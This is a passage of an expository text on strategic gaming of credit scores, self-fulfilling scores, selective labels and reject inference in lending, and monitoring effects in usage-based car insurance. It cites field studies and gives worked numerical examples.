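Björkegren and colleagues studied manipulation in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many lenders in Kenya use data on how applicants use their phones to decide on small loans, and about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time of the experiment. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that collected the same kind of data and paid small rewards instead.

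In some weeks the app only recorded what people did. In others it paid them to change one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. In their model, a person changes a behaviour by β/c, where β is the reward per unit and c is the difficulty of changing it. Their estimates imply that an extra cent per text sent would produce about 29 more texts a week, while an extra cent per outgoing call would produce about two more calls.

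In the last phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner or someone with another trait, such as high intelligence. Some participants knew only the goal, while others also saw the formula and had a calculator to test it. The standard formula for income, for example, added about 0.6 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.4 cents for each text sent.

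Among people who didn't know the formula, only 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that paid, compared with 75% among people who had seen it. Disclosure raised the standard formulas' typical error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64, averaged over all the characteristics. The researchers had also trained "strategy-robust" formulas, which account for how much each behaviour will shift once it earns money and put less weight on behaviours that are easily faked. With full disclosure, these formulas had a typical error of $4.13, which is 9.3% higher than the standard formulas' error when those were kept secret.

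For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed formulas could have been due to chance, so the evidence of a difference comes from pooling the characteristics. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with. Nobody had a loan to repay, so the experiment couldn't measure how much money a lender would lose. Still, it shows that ordinary phone users will game a formula once they can read it, and that a designer who has measured how hard the formula is to game can limit the damage in advance.

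Björkegren and colleagues find that openness hurts the lender a little, while Rajan and Xiong argue that it can help. In their model, the more data a lender collects, the better the terms it offers to people who look safe, and the more a risky borrower gains by faking. A lender can therefore reduce faking by collecting less, but only if borrowers can see how much it collects. If they can't, they won't believe a promise to hold back, and the lender will collect everything. The two results are compatible because they concern different disclosures. Rajan and Xiong's borrowers learn how much data the lender uses, while the Kenyan participants learned the weight on each behaviour.

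### When the score changes repayment

A score can also affect a borrower who does nothing to influence it. A low score brings higher interest rates, lower credit limits and more refusals, which can cause the default that the score predicted. To measure this effect, researchers need cases where a person's score changed but their risk did not.

Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, identified a scoring rule that gives different scores to borrowers with almost the same history. When someone applies to several lenders, each lender's check of their credit file counts as an inquiry, which lowers the score. Checks made within 14 days count as a single inquiry, so that people can compare offers. A borrower whose second check falls just outside the 14 days therefore scores about five points lower than one whose second check falls just inside.

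Those five points made no difference to default for people with clean records. Among people who already had serious negative marks on their files, defaults rose by 3.2 percentage points over the next two years. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for this group.

They also show that this counts as a fault under some of the usual measures of a score but not under others. In an invented example, half of all borrowers have a high score and default 2% of the time, while the other half have a low score and default 20% of the time. Suppose the low score itself raises the low group's default rate to 23%, and the model predicts both groups' rates correctly. Its squared error gets worse, from 0.090 to 0.098, because individual defaults in the low group are now harder to predict. Its AUC, which measures how well a score separates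 good borrowers from bad, improves from 73% to 74%, because more of the defaulters now have low scores. A company that judges its score by AUC would therefore rate it more highly because of defaults the score caused.

Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth found a much larger effect on an online lending marketplace, using a regulatory change in March 2020 that gave different scores to borrowers of similar risk. According to Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*, a FICO score one standard deviation higher cut the default rate by 76% over the following year. A standard deviation is far more than five points, so the two results don't conflict. But the 76% may not hold in ordinary times. During that year, relief programmes let many Americans suspend their mortgage and student-loan payments, and the Federal Reserve (2021) warned that borrowers were moving into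 safer score bands without necessarily becoming safer.

A higher score can also do harm. In *Winners and Losers of Marketplace Lending*, Chava, Paradkar and Zhang followed people who took a loan from a large online platform. Compared with neighbours who had similar credit histories but whose demand for credit went unmet, these borrowers saw their card balances fall by 42% and their scores rise by 21 points. Banks then raised their card limits. Within a year their balances had returned to their original level, and they still had the new loan to repay. In another version of the study, Chava and Paradkar report a sharp rise in card defaults, especially among subprime borrowers. The new loan makes it hard to isolate the effect of the higher score, but the study suggests that this effect depends on whether a better score brings cheaper credit or just more of it.

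### When a loan lowers the next score

Approving more people from a disadvantaged group can help it, but those who default end up worse off than before. *Life after (Soft) Default* (2023) finds that falling 90 days behind on a debt lowers an American's credit score by about 100 points at first, and that the score is still about 40 points lower after five years. The default also leaves the kind of negative mark on a credit record that made Duarte and Fonseca's borrowers vulnerable to a further drop.

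Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model to find out when extra approvals help. Write ρ for a person's chance of repaying. A borrower who repays gains c₊ points of credit score, and one who defaults changes by c₋, a negative number. The expected change for a borrower is

Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

and the effect on a group is the total of these changes for everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group. People who are refused keep the score they had.

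If repaying a loan adds 25 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100, a loan raises the expected score only of people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. If the bank earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 90 on each default, it profits on average only from borrowers whose chance is above 90%. Suppose the bank lends to the safest borrowers first in a group of 100 people, of whom 20 have a 95% chance of repaying, 30 have an 85% chance and 50 have a 70% chance.

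| People approved | Who they are | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The safest 20 | +3.8 |
| 50 | The safest 20 and the middle 30 | +5.6 |
| 80 | The same 50 and 30 of the riskiest | +1.9 |
| 100 | Everyone | −0.6 |

A bank that seeks only profit approves 20 applicants. Lending to the middle 30 as well would help the group but reduce the bank's profit. With 80 approvals, the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would with 20, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. With 100 approvals, the average score falls, which they call active harm.

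A fairness rule can push a bank to any of these points. Demographic parity, a common rule, requires equal approval rates for both groups. If the other group is much larger and the bank approves 80% of it, the bank will raise this group's rate to about 80% too, which does relative harm. Another rule, equality of opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can lead to improvement, no change or decline. They also prove that in some settings demographic parity lowers a group's scores while equality of opportunity does not. Extra approvals are more likely to help if the bank has been underestimating the group. If the middle 30 actually repay as often as the safest 20, the bank has been refusing people who would have gained from a loan and earned it a profit.

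Liu and colleagues also prove that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score, provided that every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. That condition can fail when credit is expensive. If the bank earned 40 on each repaid loan and lost 60 on each default, it would expect to profit from anyone with a repayment chance above 60%. Even without a fairness rule, it would lend to all 100 people, and their average score would fall.

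A credit score is a narrow measure of how someone is doing. Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) studied a bank in Paraguay that used a strict algorithmic cut-off to offer loans to people it could not assess in the usual way. They compared applicants just above the cut-off with those just below. The eligible applicants later had lower credit scores, which Liu and colleagues would count as harm. But there was only limited evidence that they had more unpaid debt, and some reported significant economic benefits. They had also since applied for more credit elsewhere, which may partly explain their lower scores.

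Instead of either fairness rule, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the loans that raise the group's average score the most, within a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, that means lending to the middle 30 and stopping there. The bank would need to know that these people have an 85% chance of repaying, but if it has always refused them, it has no repayment records to learn that from.

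## Lending: outcomes that are never recorded

A bank sees whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so it has no repayment records for people it has always refused. This makes repayment a selective label. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same difficulty with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have missed a hearing only if the judge releases them.

A new lender might begin with a crude rule, such as approving the people with the best credit scores. It trains its first model on those borrowers' repayment records, then trains its second on the records of borrowers the first model approved. Each model learns only from people the previous rule or model approved, but it has to assess everyone who applies.

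### Mistakes that retraining cannot fix

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 15%. Suppose also that 10% of applicants in their first two years of self-employment would default, but the model predicts 25%. The lender refuses them all. When the lender retrains the model, it has no new repayment records from this group, so the model has to extrapolate from other borrowers again and will probably make much the same mistake.

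The opposite mistake doesn't last. If the model predicts a 10% default rate for people who default at 25%, the lender approves them and loses money, and the next model learns from the losses. Retraining therefore tends to remove the errors that let bad borrowers in, but not those that keep good borrowers out. A held-out test won't find the remaining errors either, because its records also come from approved applicants. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes this as a general problem, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

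Banks that screen new accounts for fraud commonly make this problem worse by labelling every application they blocked as fraud when they train the next model. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this practice on more than 500,000 applications to a large bank, retraining the model each month. By the fourth round, the model was blocking about 30% of honest older applicants and 15% of honest younger ones. The bank's team would have believed that it was blocking 5% of honest applicants, and could not have noticed the error because its test data also labelled the wrongly blocked people as fraudsters.

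### Reasons the model can see, and a loan officer's reasons

How much the missing outcomes matter depends on why they are missing. Write X for an applicant's features, y for whether they would default, and a for whether the lender approved them. Statisticians say that outcomes are *missing at random* if

P(a | X, y) = P(a | X)

Outcomes are *missing at random* if, among people with the same recorded features X, those the lender approved would default as often as those it refused. The name is confusing because the lender may have refused people by a strict rule. The condition holds if the lender always followed its model and kept every feature the model used. Outcomes are *missing not at random* if the decision also depended on something that is related to repayment but not included in X.

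A loan officer's override is the standard example. Suppose 100 applicants have identical features and a score good enough for approval. An officer reads their bank statements and refuses 40 who seem to be struggling. If the lender had approved everyone, 10 of those 40 and 3 of the other 60 would have defaulted. The true default rate at this score is 13%, but the lender records outcomes only for the 60 people the officer approved, and their rate is 5%. The next model, trained on those records, will predict 5%. If the lender then stops using the officer, it will have more than twice as many defaults as it expects.

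Officers also override the score in the applicant's favour. *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) mentions officers who lend despite a rejection by the score because they have seen proof that the applicant is creditworthy. The few low scorers in the records are then better risks than low scorers in general. Some outcomes are missing because an approved applicant took a better offer elsewhere, as in the winner's curse. A change in the available data can have a similar effect. When Finland's credit register began deleting repaid defaults, lenders that had refused people because of those defaults could no longer see the reason for the refusal.

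A lender can't tell from its records which situation it is in. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that a test would have to compare the outcomes of refused applicants with those of approved applicants who had the same features, but the refused applicants' outcomes are missing.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that the usual statistical corrections may not work even if the officer has no hidden information. One common correction is to reweight the records. If a lender approved one in five applicants of some type, it can count each of those borrowers five times. But if it approved no newly self-employed applicants, it has no records of them to reweight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results, assuming that outcomes are missing at random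 and that every type of applicant has some chance of approval. Where the decision-maker may have known more than the model, it gives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain measures of error.

### A lender that approved some people without scoring them

To measure the damage, researchers need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation, in which those outcomes are known, and data from Monedo, an online lender where three of the five researchers worked. Monedo made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. The data cover 39,579 applicants it approved after scoring, 18,047 it refused, and 1,967 it lent to without scoring. Among the unscored borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those approved after scoring.

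The simulated lender works through 500 batches of applicants. In each batch, it approves the people with the lowest predicted risk, finds out who repaid and retrains its model. Kozodoi and colleagues then estimated the share of loans that would go bad if the lender approved the best-scoring 20% to 40% of people. The estimate was 1.4% when they tested the model on previously accepted applicants, but the true figure in a fresh sample of everyone who might apply was about 21%.

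In the first test, the model picks the best people from a group that earlier models had already filtered. The fresh sample also includes types of people absent from the model's training data, and the model mistakenly gives some of them good scores. The gap was far smaller at Monedo, where tests on accepted applicants typically missed the true bad-loan rate by 3.6 percentage points. The simulation is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

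Kozodoi and colleagues propose Bayesian evaluation, which puts the refused applicants back into the test. Nobody knows whether these applicants would have repaid, so a computer draws their outcomes at random, using the risk that the lender's existing model gave each person. Someone with a 30% risk counts as a defaulter in about 30% of the draws. The computer calculates the new model's bad-loan rate, or any other measure, as if the drawn outcomes were real, then repeats this with new draws until the average settles.

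Suppose a lender approved 60 of 100 applicants and 3 of those 60 defaulted, a default rate of 5%. If the 40 people it refused had an average predicted risk of 30%, about 12 of them will default in each draw, and the default rate for all 100 applicants will be about 15%.

At Monedo, this method cut the typical error in the bad-loan rate from 3.6 points to 1.3. It also cut the typical error in the estimate of the model's AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. AUC measures how well a score separates good borrowers from bad, with 1 being perfect.

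Bayesian evaluation draws the missing outcomes from the old model's predictions, so it can reproduce that model's errors. Kozodoi and colleagues found that even badly distorted predictions gave better estimates than leaving out the refused applicants. But for the new self-employed, the computer would draw defaults at the old model's rate of 25%, and the test would repeat the original mistake. The method can roughly estimate how risky a lender's applicants are as a whole, but it can't reveal that the lender has misjudged one group.

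### Guessing the missing outcomes

Reject inference goes a step further and uses the refused applicants to train the model as well as to test it. The version that Kozodoi and colleagues developed, *bias-aware self-learning*, labels only those refused applicants whose outcomes it can guess with some confidence:

1. An algorithm compares each refused applicant with the accepted ones. The lender sets aside the people who are most unlike them, because any guess would be unreliable, and the people who are most like them, because they would add little.
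2. A simple model, trained on the accepted borrowers, scores a random sample of the remaining people. Those with the lowest predicted risks get the label "repaid" and those with the highest get "defaulted". The people in between get no label. The lender adds more defaulters than repayers, since refused applicants are riskier on the whole.
3. A more powerful model trains on the accepted borrowers and the newly labelled people together.
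4. The lender checks this model with Bayesian evaluation. If the result has improved, it goes back to step 2 for another round. When the improvement stops, it keeps the best model so far.

This raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 on Monedo's unscored borrowers. Out of 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad borrower, the new model would rank about 18 more pairs correctly. If Monedo approved the best-scoring 20% to 40% of applicants, its bad-loan rate would fall from 23.9% to 22.1%.

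In the simulation, the best models on most measures came from labelling only about 9% of the refused applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data look like the full population of applicants, but the harm from wrong guesses outweighed the benefit of the extra data.

The 2025 article estimates that correcting the training data with reject inference would raise a lender's return by up to 2.07 cents per dollar lent, while correcting the test with Bayesian evaluation would raise it by up to 5.76 cents. On a $375 loan, the average size in the calculation, that is about $8 and $22. Lenders use test results to decide how many people to approve, so a lender that relies on an optimistic test will approve too many.

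The two gains come from different exercises, though. For reject inference, the lender's approval rate stayed within Monedo's usual range of 20% to 40%, while for Bayesian evaluation the lender could choose any rate between 10% and 50%, which left more room for an expensive mistake. The loan sizes and interest rates also came from American statistics, not Monedo's records.

### Whether reject inference works

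Researchers have disputed for decades whether reject inference, which estimates the unrecorded outcomes of refused applicants, can work. *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) reviewed several families of methods, including extending a model built on accepted applicants to the rest. The dispute is difficult to settle because very few lenders know how the people they refused would have repaid.

Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, studied a British lender that occasionally approved almost everyone and absorbed the losses in order to get a complete set of records. Its normal standard would have approved about two-thirds of applicants. A model trained only on that group predicted repayment among all applicants as well as a model trained on everyone.

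Banasik and Crook therefore invented a much stricter lender that approves only the top fifth of applicants. A model trained on that fifth classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for a model trained on everyone. Predicting that everyone would repay would have been right for 66.6%. About two-thirds of the gap between the two models came from a badly placed cut-off. If the strict lender had known what share of all applicants would repay, it could have moved the cut-off and classified 72.6% correctly with the same model.

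Neither of the two reject inference methods tested narrowed the gap. Reweighting reduced the share of correct classifications to 69.2%. It used 167 borrowers who had barely been approved to represent 5,157 rejected applicants, and those 167 repaid too well to be representative. The second method, which tries to estimate the effect of hidden reasons for refusal, made almost no difference. Using both reduced the share to 56.8%, well below the share the lender would have classified correctly by approving everyone.

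Ehrhardt and colleagues show mathematically why some methods can't help with logistic regression, a common credit-scoring model that adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. If a lender fills in each missing outcome with the model's own predicted probability and then refits the model, it gets exactly the same model back, because the added data contain only what the model already implied. An in-house method at Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, the French lender that supplied the study's data, was equivalent to this.

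Other methods do change the model, but they rely on an assumption that nobody can check against records. In *parcelling*, for example, the modeller assumes that a refused applicant is riskier than an accepted one with the same score, by a factor such as 1.15. Ehrhardt and colleagues also tested methods on three sets of real loans, treating some actual borrowers as if the lender had refused them. No method reliably beat ignoring the refused applicants. Ehrhardt and colleagues advise a lender that uses logistic regression to ignore them too, unless it has real information about them or about how it made its decisions.

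They also criticised a 2019 forerunner of Kozodoi and colleagues' method, because its inventors had measured its success using guessed outcomes. The Monedo study answers this objection by using real outcomes from people who had not gone through the scoring. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Ehrhardt and colleagues limit their advice to logistic regression and similar models, while Kozodoi and colleagues' main model is built from decision trees. Ehrhardt and colleagues accept that models of that kind can go wrong when refused applicants are missing, even if nothing is hidden.

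The older methods also did poorly at Monedo. None raised the AUC by more than 0.006, and labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter cut it to 0.668. Kozodoi and colleagues call reject inference a hard problem with modest potential. Monedo made its decisions automatically, so officers' private knowledge probably played little part in them. In the simulation, once officers overrode more than about a fifth of decisions, a method designed to account for such hidden knowledge did better than bias-aware self-learning.

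Newer work has not settled the argument. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* presents a method that beats competing ones on measures designed for reject inference but only about matches them on AUC, so its value depends on which measure a lender trusts. On present evidence, reject inference can improve a model slightly when done carefully, but it can easily make the model worse when it isn't. Both studies with real outcomes for nearly all types of applicant suggest that a lender gains more from knowing how risky its applicants are overall than from such an improvement.

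### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can get that knowledge directly by lending to some of the people it would normally refuse. To estimate a default rate p to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

loans. For the new self-employed, whose true rate is 10%, this comes to 138. An estimate of 10% that is accurate to within 5 points is just enough to show that the segment belongs below the lender's 15% cut-off. The lender has to choose the 138 people at random, because if an officer picked them, they would be better risks than the rest of the segment.

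The cost of the test depends on how many of the borrowers default. Suppose each loan is for $1,000, and the lender earns $150 if the borrower repays and loses $850 if they default. The lender then breaks even at a default rate of 15%, so it sets its cut-off there. Suppose also, as in the earlier example of credit scores, that repaying adds 25 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100.

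| Expected result of 138 random approvals | If 10% default | If 25% default |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 14 | 35 |
| Lender's profit or loss | $6,900 profit | $13,800 loss |
| Average change in a borrower's score | +12.5 | −6.3 |

The test pays for itself if the model is wrong about the segment. Otherwise, the lender loses $13,800 once and can stop. If 1,000 people from this segment apply each year after the test and 10% of them would default, approving them all earns $50,000 a year. Counting only the first year, the test is worth running if the lender thinks there is at least a one in five chance that the true default rate is 10% rather than 25%.

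Test loans are harder to justify in real portfolios. Ehrhardt and colleagues call a group of applicants accepted without any filter "theoretically perfect", but they say that building a whole new model this way would cost a bank more than it would pay for a small gain in accuracy. Monedo's 1,967 unscored loans produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. A lender with 20 doubtful segments would need thousands of test loans, and the model may well be right about most of those segments.

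Lenders can keep the cost down by using random approvals only for applicants whose results could change a lending decision, so people with a predicted risk of 18% are better candidates than people at 60%. The lender can also approve a small random share of each segment, perhaps one person in 20, and count each of them 20 times when it retrains its model. Reweighting then works as intended, because every type of applicant has a known chance of approval. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates the lender's choice to the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a gambler can learn what a slot machine pays only by playing it. Each loan brings in information as well as profit or loss, and the information is worth most early on, when the lender can still use it for many later decisions.

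A lender whose loan decisions are made by people may already have something close to an experiment. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one officer may approve an applicant whom another would refuse. Suppose a lender assigns applications to its officers at random. A strict officer approves 60 of every 100 applicants, of whom 3 default, and a lenient one approves 80, of whom 6 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 people account for 3 defaults, a rate of 15%. This comparison costs the lender nothing, but it gives no information about the 20 people whom both officers would refuse, and a fully automated lender has no officers to compare.

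Random approval may also seem unfair, because two people with identical applications can get different answers by luck. That is hard to justify to the one who needed the loan and didn't get it. But without random approvals, the lender may keep refusing a whole group because of an error it cannot discover. Luck seems easier to defend when it gives someone a chance they would not otherwise have had, provided the loan is likely to help them.

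Whether it does is partly an empirical question. *Expanding credit access using randomized supply decisions to estimate impacts* (2006) describes an experiment in which a high-interest South African lender approved some loans at random, and argues that wider access to consumer credit can improve people's welfare. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), by Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, tested this in Nigeria with a lender that makes small loans through a phone app. (Björkegren and Blumenstock also worked on the Kenyan phone experiment.) The lender approved a random 4% of new applicants whatever their credit score, unless it suspected fraud. First loans ranged from about $3 to $35, at 15% to 22% interest a month.

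After about three months, people approved for loans they would otherwise have been refused scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on subjective well-being, mostly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. The study found no large effects, good or bad, on income or spending. These results are encouraging, but the main analysis includes only 1,618 of the 46,937 people in the experiment, since most did not complete the phone survey. Three months is also too short to see what happens to someone whose debts build up.

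An average benefit can also hide harm to those who default. In the Nigerian sample, 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once, and the lender barred defaulters from borrowing again. In Malawi, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2022) found that access to digital loans did not reduce people's financial well-being on average, but most borrowers repaid late and paid high fees. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* notes that many people default because of a temporary setback, and that lenders usually refuse to lend to them afterwards. A lender that approves people it expects to default could reduce this harm by keeping the test loans small, charging no late fees, and letting those who fall behind borrow again once they have repaid.

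## Insurance: drivers who change when they are monitored

A car insurer handles its customers' claims, so it doesn't have the lender's problem of missing outcomes among the people it covers. But accidents are rare. In the largest study of monitored driving, the average customer filed a liability claim, for harm to other people or their property, about once in ten years. Someone who has gone three years without a claim may be careful or just lucky, and the insurer often can't tell which from its other information, such as age, address and type of car.

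*Usage-based insurance* adds data on how each customer drives. But customers know that the insurer is recording them and that the results affect what they pay. The data therefore show how people drive when monitored, and the insurer often uses that data to set prices for a period after monitoring ends.

### From the car to the premium

Insurers collect the data through a small device that plugs into the car or, more commonly now, through a phone app that uses location and motion sensors. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual American arrangement. The insurer monitors a new participant for three to six months, and the app shows them scores and tips. The insurer then quotes a price for the next policy, normally with a discount based on the scores, though very risky drivers may pay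 more. Every major car insurer in the United States offers such a programme and one in four drivers opts in, according to Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026).

Ebert and colleagues used an app with the same scoring software as many insurers' apps. The app rates each trip from 0 to 100 on speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and handheld phone use. Speeding means going at least 10 mph over the limit, and a hard brake is a deceleration of at least 0.3 g, enough to throw the driver's head forward. A braking score of 90 corresponds to roughly three hard brakes per 100 miles. The software company keeps the exact formula secret.

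The measurements contain errors. SWOV's *What is the effect of usage-based vehicle insurance*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute, notes that a device in the car can't identify the driver and that satellite positioning is unreliable near tall buildings. A phone app has to infer whether its owner is the driver or a passenger. In the app that Ebert and colleagues used, people can correct this inference, so a driver could in principle claim to have been a passenger on a bad trip.

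Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, write a typical American pricing rule as

price = base rate × driver × vehicle × location × past record × level of cover + loading

where each word after the base rate stands for a number above or below 1, and the loading covers overheads and profit. Monitoring adds another multiplier. The insurer in their study took an average of 4.6% off the first six months' price for joining, regardless of how the customer drove. It then adjusted later prices by the monitoring score, which gave the average participant an extra 7% off. On a premium of $380, the average for six months of liability cover, that is about $17 at first and $27 at each renewal.

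### Who opts in, and how they drive while monitored

If monitored drivers have fewer accidents, safer people may have chosen monitoring, or monitoring may have made people drive more safely. The insurer needs to know how much each contributes, because a driver who was already safe will probably still be safe next year, but the effect of monitoring may disappear when the device comes out of the car.

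Jin and Vasserman separated the two using records of more than 1 million customers of a large American insurer between 2012 and 2016. New customers could choose to use a plug-in device for roughly 100 to 150 days. It recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, and could beep when the driver did something that counted against them. Customers knew which behaviours mattered but not the formula. The insurer offered monitoring only once, at the start, so participants' later claims reflect how they drove without it.

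Comparing each driver's claims during and after monitoring isn't enough, because claims might change over time for other reasons. Jin and Vasserman therefore used a *difference-in-differences* design, which subtracts the change among customers who were never monitored. These are the figures before any adjustment for the kinds of people in each group:

| Liability claims per driver in six months | Monitored at first | Never monitored |
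|---|---|---|
| First six months | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| Later periods | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Change | +0.007 | −0.001 |

Claims rose by 0.007 when monitoring ended but fell by 0.001 in the comparison group, so the two changes differ by 0.008. Adjusting for the drivers' characteristics and level of cover raises the difference to 0.009, which means that claims were 23% lower in the monitored period. The device was in the car for an average of only 142 days of that period. Jin and Vasserman calculate that monitoring for the full six months would have cut claims by 29.5%, which is the basis for their headline result that drivers become 30% safer while monitored.

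The design is valid only if claims in the two groups would have followed the same trend without monitoring. Researchers usually check this by looking at earlier periods, but the insurer had no records of people before they became customers. Jin and Vasserman instead looked at later periods, when nobody was monitored, and found that the gap between the groups stayed steady. This supports the assumption, but it can't rule out a difference in trends limited to people's first months with an insurer.

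In the first six months, monitored drivers averaged 0.014 fewer claims than similar drivers without the device. Monitoring accounts for 0.009 of that gap, or 64%. The remaining 0.005 is selection, meaning that the volunteers were safer drivers anyway. An insurer that used the whole gap to predict how these people would drive after monitoring ends would overestimate their advantage almost threefold.

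Some of the 0.005 could also come from learning, if drivers stayed a little more careful after monitoring ended. Jin and Vasserman tested for this using drivers' earlier speeding violations and found no clear evidence.

The study counts claims, so drivers who learned to score well on the sensor without becoming safer can't explain its result. Liability claims also involve someone else, so a driver can't easily hide them to protect a discount. But the 30% applies to volunteers, who may be better able to change their driving than people who refused. The study also can't separate the effect of being monitored from the effect of the discount, because everyone with a device had both.

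Of the drivers who started monitoring, 27% didn't finish. Nearly all of them dropped out during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them what discount to expect and leaving cost nothing. The insurer's complete driving records therefore come from people who volunteered and then decided that their projected discount was good enough to continue.

Even so, the scores predicted claims after monitoring ended. Claims were 60% lower among the best-scoring fifth of participants than among unmonitored drivers, and 40% higher among the worst-scoring fifth.

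### Why the unmonitored drivers' prices did not spiral

The insurer did not raise the price for customers who turned monitoring down. In theory, as in Akerlof's used-car market, that price could have risen as the safest drivers joined the voluntary programme, leading more drivers to join until everyone was monitored. Economists call this *unravelling*.

The main reason is that most people didn't want the device. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would need to expect a gain of $93 to accept it, whether because of privacy, the effort of driving carefully or the bother of deciding. The typical discount was about $44 in the first year. Only around 15% of eligible customers completed the programme in the three states they used for this part of the analysis.

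So few people left the unmonitored group that its average risk hardly changed. If 15 in 100 customers would average 0.039 claims each in six months without monitoring, and the other 85 would average 0.044, removing the 15 raises the group's average by less than 2%. The insurer therefore has little reason to increase the price for those who remain.

Competition also held prices down. Until the second half of 2016, no other insurer offered monitoring in those three states, so a customer who faced a surcharge for refusing it could buy ordinary insurance elsewhere. Inertia had the same effect because it kept other companies' safe drivers from switching to this insurer for the monitoring discount. The average customer gave up $284 a year by not switching to a better offer.

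State regulators disliked price increases, which gave the insurer another reason not to impose a surcharge. Jin and Vasserman calculated the prices that would have maximized its profit without this pressure. The insurer would have charged unmonitored customers only 2.7% more, but given new participants a 22.1% discount for joining. Monitored customers would then have made up 4.4% of the whole market instead of 3.0%. If the insurer also had to share its scores with competitors, they could have won over the drivers it had found to be safe, so it would have cut the joining discount to 8.3%, and the monitored share would have fallen to 3.4%.

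These results come from a time when monitoring was unusual. Now that one in four American drivers opts in, those who refuse may be noticeably riskier than average, and they have fewer insurers to turn to that lack data on which drivers are safer. Jin and Vasserman avoid applying their model to such a market.

### When riskier drivers change more

The monitoring effect would be easy to correct if it were the same for everyone. An insurer that knew monitoring cut every driver's claims by 30% could divide each driver's monitored claim rate by 0.7 to estimate the unmonitored rate. This correction fails if riskier drivers change more than safe ones, which may well happen because they have more bad habits to suspend.

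Suppose one driver would file 0.05 claims a year without monitoring and another would file 0.15. Monitoring reduces the safer driver's rate by 10% and the riskier driver's by 50%.

| Claims per year | Safer driver | Riskier driver | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without monitoring | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| While monitored | 0.045 | 0.075 | 1.7 |
| Monitored rate, corrected for the average effect | 0.075 | 0.125 | 1.7 |

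If a claim costs $4,000, the two drivers will cost the insurer $200 and $600 a year once monitoring ends. A model trained on the monitored records predicts costs of $180 and $300, so the insurer undercharges the riskier driver by half.

The last row shows what happens if the insurer knows about the monitoring effect but assumes it is the same for both drivers. Their combined claims fell by 40%, from 0.20 to 0.12, so the insurer divides both monitored rates by 0.6. It now expects costs of $300 and $500. The total is right, but the safer driver pays $100 too much and the riskier one $100 too little. As in lending, a competitor with better information could take the safer customer and leave the insurer with the riskier one.

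*The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025) reports this pattern in a year-long randomised experiment that an insurer ran with a major Asian car rental firm. Drivers drove less harshly when monitored, and those who were habitually riskier changed more. An insurer that allows for a monitoring effect but overlooks that riskier drivers change more can more than double the share of drivers it puts in the wrong risk class. It would then do worse than a traditional insurer that has no driving data and sorts customers by their profiles.

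Drivers end up in the wrong class when monitoring hides the differences between them or reverses their order. The riskier driver in the example has a monitored rate of 0.075, the same as someone much safer who would file 0.083 claims without monitoring and improves by 10%. If the riskier driver improved by 75% instead of 50%, their monitored rate would be 0.0375, lower than that of the safer driver in the example.

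An insurer can recover part of the lost information by training its model to predict claims made after the monitoring period. The model could then learn that a monitored rate of 0.075 tends to go with a much higher rate later. But, like the lender's adjustment for applicants who exaggerate, this can't distinguish between two drivers with identical records who changed their driving by different amounts. It is also slow, because the insurer has to wait until many drivers have had accidents.

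The good predictions in Jin and Vasserman's study are consistent with this, because the insurer's scores could sort drivers well on average and still be wrong about those who had changed the most. Jin and Vasserman found no systematic differences in the monitoring effect between customers of different ages, records or levels of cover. But the differences that Lee and colleagues found are linked to people's underlying driving habits, which an insurer can't look up. Jin and Vasserman's pricing model treats the effect as the same for everyone, so it wasn't built to detect such a link. They also studied American volunteers, whereas Lee and colleagues studied rental customers.

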